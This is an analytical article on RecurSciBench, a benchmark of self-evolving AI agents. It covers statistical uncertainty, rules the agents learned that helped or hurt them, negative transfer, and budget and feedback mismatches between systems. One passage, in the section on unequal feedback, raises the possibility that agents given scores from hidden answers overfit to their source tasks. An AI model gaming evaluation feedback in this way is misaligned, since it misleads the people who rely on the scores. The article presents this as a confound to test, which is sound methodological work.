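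These standard errors estimate only how much the scores would vary if the same frozen agents attempted the same tasks again, and the estimates are rough because there are at most three runs per task. They leave out two other sources of uncertainty that are probably larger.

Each field has only five tasks, and a different five might give another result. Xu and colleagues report that EvoScientist's gain in physics came from two tasks. Physics accounts for 1.8 of the 2.24 percentage points in its overall gain, so most of EvoScientist's best result depends on two of the 20 tasks.

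The other is the evolution itself, which the researchers ran only once for each system and source. A second run could produce different lessons. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated every experiment in *Hyperagents* five times and found large differences between runs. For example, when they removed the archive of earlier agents from HyperAgents, its median score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper was zero, but the 95% confidence interval reached 0.56. A single run of that version might have made it look either useless or fairly good.

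### A rule that hurt and a rule that helped

The logs show that, while evolving on the modelling tasks, HyperAgents found that cross-validation had made its chosen models look more accurate than they were. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. HyperAgents stored a rule to submit the simplest model when several score within one standard error of the best.

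This rule is a sensible precaution against overfitting, and statisticians use similar ones, but on one test task it led the agent to discard useful information. The task was to predict carbon dioxide flux (the rate at which the gas passes between the surface and the air) for every half-hour of 2018 from the weather at the time. The training data covered the three previous years, and the agent tested each model on one year after training it on the other two.

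An average over three years is very imprecise. Suppose a model's errors in the three years are 2.0, 2.6 and 3.2. The mean is 2.6 and its standard error is 0.35, so under the rule, any model with an average error up to 2.95 counts as equally good. On the real task, a table of historical averages for each month and time of day fell within the margin. Two of the three evolved runs submitted this table, which uses no weather data, and the third averaged it with a weather-based model. The evolved runs scored 0.468–0.489, lower than all three original runs, which had used weather data.

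EvoScientist learned a more useful rule from curve-fitting tasks in chemistry: validation should imitate the real test. This matters when a task requires predictions beyond the observed range. If an agent hides random points from the middle of a curve, it learns which model fills gaps well, but that model may be badly wrong past the observed range. Hiding the end of the curve instead tests how well a model predicts beyond the data it was fitted to.

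Two physics tasks had this structure, and in five of the six evolved runs on them, the agent held out the end of the data. One task was to predict the later part of a force measurement on laminated material. All three evolved runs scored between 0.691 and 0.751, with less than half the reference solution's error, and scored higher than all three original runs. The other task concerned light emitted by a series of doped glasses. A quadratic trend did better than a linear one in validation over the full range, and the two runs that chose the quadratic trend also scored higher than all the original runs.

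The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so the scores alone are weak evidence for the explanations. If evolution made no difference, all three evolved runs on a task would score below all three original runs one time in 20, or about 24 times in 478 task comparisons. The logs are more convincing because they show the agents applying a stored rule and choosing a different model as a result.

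EvoScientist also learned to check its own output, with no clear overall effect. After the analysis tasks, it wrote a program to do this in 38 of 60 test runs, compared with 2 of 60 before. On a task about cracks in metal, one such program revealed that a bug had made the predictions constant within each specimen, and fixing it gave a better score than any original run. But when the agent had chosen a poor model for some infrared spectra, the check only confirmed that it had calculated that model's predictions correctly.

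### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when experience makes an agent worse at a new task. The carbon dioxide task is a plausible example, but experiments that control what the agent has learned provide the clearest evidence.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave agents a simple job, such as scheduling a meeting, and then changed how the software worked without telling them. In some tests, for instance, priority 1 changed from the highest priority to the lowest, and the documentation gave only the range of allowed values. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 63% of these tests. Experience with the current version raised this to 100%, but experience with the old version lowered it to 23%. GLM-5.3-Flash was one of the six models tested.

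Once the agents had earlier experience, whether valid or outdated, they checked the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. RecurSciBench's scientific tasks don't change in this way, so the size of the effect may be very different there. But HyperAgents made a similar mistake on the carbon dioxide task when it applied a rule without checking whether the rule suited the new data.

One possible remedy is to store general lessons rather than detailed records. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, full records of earlier commands lowered the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs from 31.5% to 27.0%, while short general insights raised it to 36.0%. Across six benchmarks, the insights raised the average by 3.7 percentage points.

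However, a general lesson can lower scores when an agent applies it to an unsuitable task. After evolving on physics tasks, HyperAgents stored the lesson that simple, smooth models do better on small scientific datasets. On a task that involved estimating chlorophyll in leaves, all three runs then mixed a simple linear model into their predictions and scored below all the original runs. Xu and colleagues recommend that agents store each lesson with the conditions under which it is useful, as EvoScientist's original memory was designed to do.

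A good lesson helps only if the new tasks involve the problem it solves. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a memory built from failures on 16 customer-service tasks raised the success rate on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 percentage points. It gave no such benefit where the new tasks did not contain the failures it was meant to repair. RecurSciBench does not select its test tasks to match particular lessons, so an average over all 20 may hide a benefit on the few tasks where a lesson applies.

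### The systems did not receive the same feedback

Comparing an agent with its own earlier version is fair here, because both attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. Comparing gains across systems is harder, because only three of the four received scores based on the hidden answers to their source tasks. Those three used the scores to plan experiments, revise the harness or choose which version to develop further. EvoScientist received no such scores because its workflow has no way to receive them.

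EvoScientist was also the only system that improved in all six cases. The systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that seeing scores leads agents to overfit to their source tasks. A better test would give EvoScientist the scores, or withhold them from SIA-H, and keep everything else the same.

The systems also choose their final versions differently. HyperAgents keeps the version with the best score on the source tasks, which can be the original agent, while SIA-H keeps the last complete version, even if an earlier one was better. Keeping the last version can be risky. In *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), one evolving agent solved 34 of its 80 training tasks at first, six after the fourth round of updates because of a fault in its harness, and 43 after the fifth. If the updates had stopped after the fourth round, keeping the last version would have meant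 keeping the faulty one. Xu and colleagues do not report whether something similar happened to SIA-H.

The evaluation didn't match computing budgets either. After evolving on the modelling tasks, SIA-H read 7.0 million tokens per test task, up from 2.7 million, and still did worse. HyperAgents read about a quarter fewer tokens than before. The published token counts cover only the test tasks, so they exclude what each system used for learning.

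RecurSciBench also used some of the systems differently from their developers' experiments. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), the system repeatedly revised its harness for the same task. Its accuracy at identifying criminal charges from Chinese case descriptions rose from 13.5% to 50.0% without any change to the model's weights, but a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the updates after reading the scores. In RecurSciBench, SIA-H made only two versions per source task and then had to solve different problems.

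HyperAgents evolved for only four rounds in RecurSciBench, whereas its developers used 80 to 100. In their runs, the agent also improved on unseen tasks, for example from 8.4% to 26.7% on a coding benchmark. More rounds might therefore have helped in RecurSciBench, though they might also have let HyperAgents collect more rules that suit only the source tasks.

### One backbone model and 20 test tasks

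Because every system used GLM-5.3-Flash, the results do not show how much evolution would help another model. A weaker model might gain more from stored advice, but it might also be worse at writing it. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three automatic methods of learning from experience across three models, two harnesses and four kinds of task. Every method lowered performance in at least one combination.

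Memento, which shows the agent the most similar case from its training, lowered the average score by 2.4 percentage points with Qwen3.5-27B and raised it by 1.5 points with the larger Qwen3.5-397B. The negative average came entirely from software bugs in one harness, where the success rate fell from 45.8% to 9.5%. Without that combination, Memento would have raised the smaller model's average score too. This is better evidence that a memory can fail badly in a particular setup than that small models generally learn less from experience.

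What an agent learns may also suit only the model it learned with. When Zheng and colleagues moved a harness evolved with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to other models, a GLM model solved four more of 55 test tasks and GPT-5.4 solved two fewer. Differences this small could be chance. Still, anyone using an evolved harness with a new model should test it again first.

The small number of test tasks is the more serious limit. Even if repeated runs were the only source of uncertainty, the true gain would have to be about 4% for RecurSciBench to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is larger than any overall gain in the study. The benchmark could therefore miss a useful improvement of 2% in most experiments, so its results do not show that evolution has no effect.

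Gao and colleagues chose 267 test tasks that each shared at least one useful procedure with a training task. This makes learning easier to detect, but their gains don't measure how much an agent would improve on tasks picked at random. RecurSciBench's automatic generator could provide more tasks without selecting them this way. Using 80 test tasks instead of 20 would roughly halve the standard errors, although the researchers would still need to repeat the evolution to find out how much its results vary.
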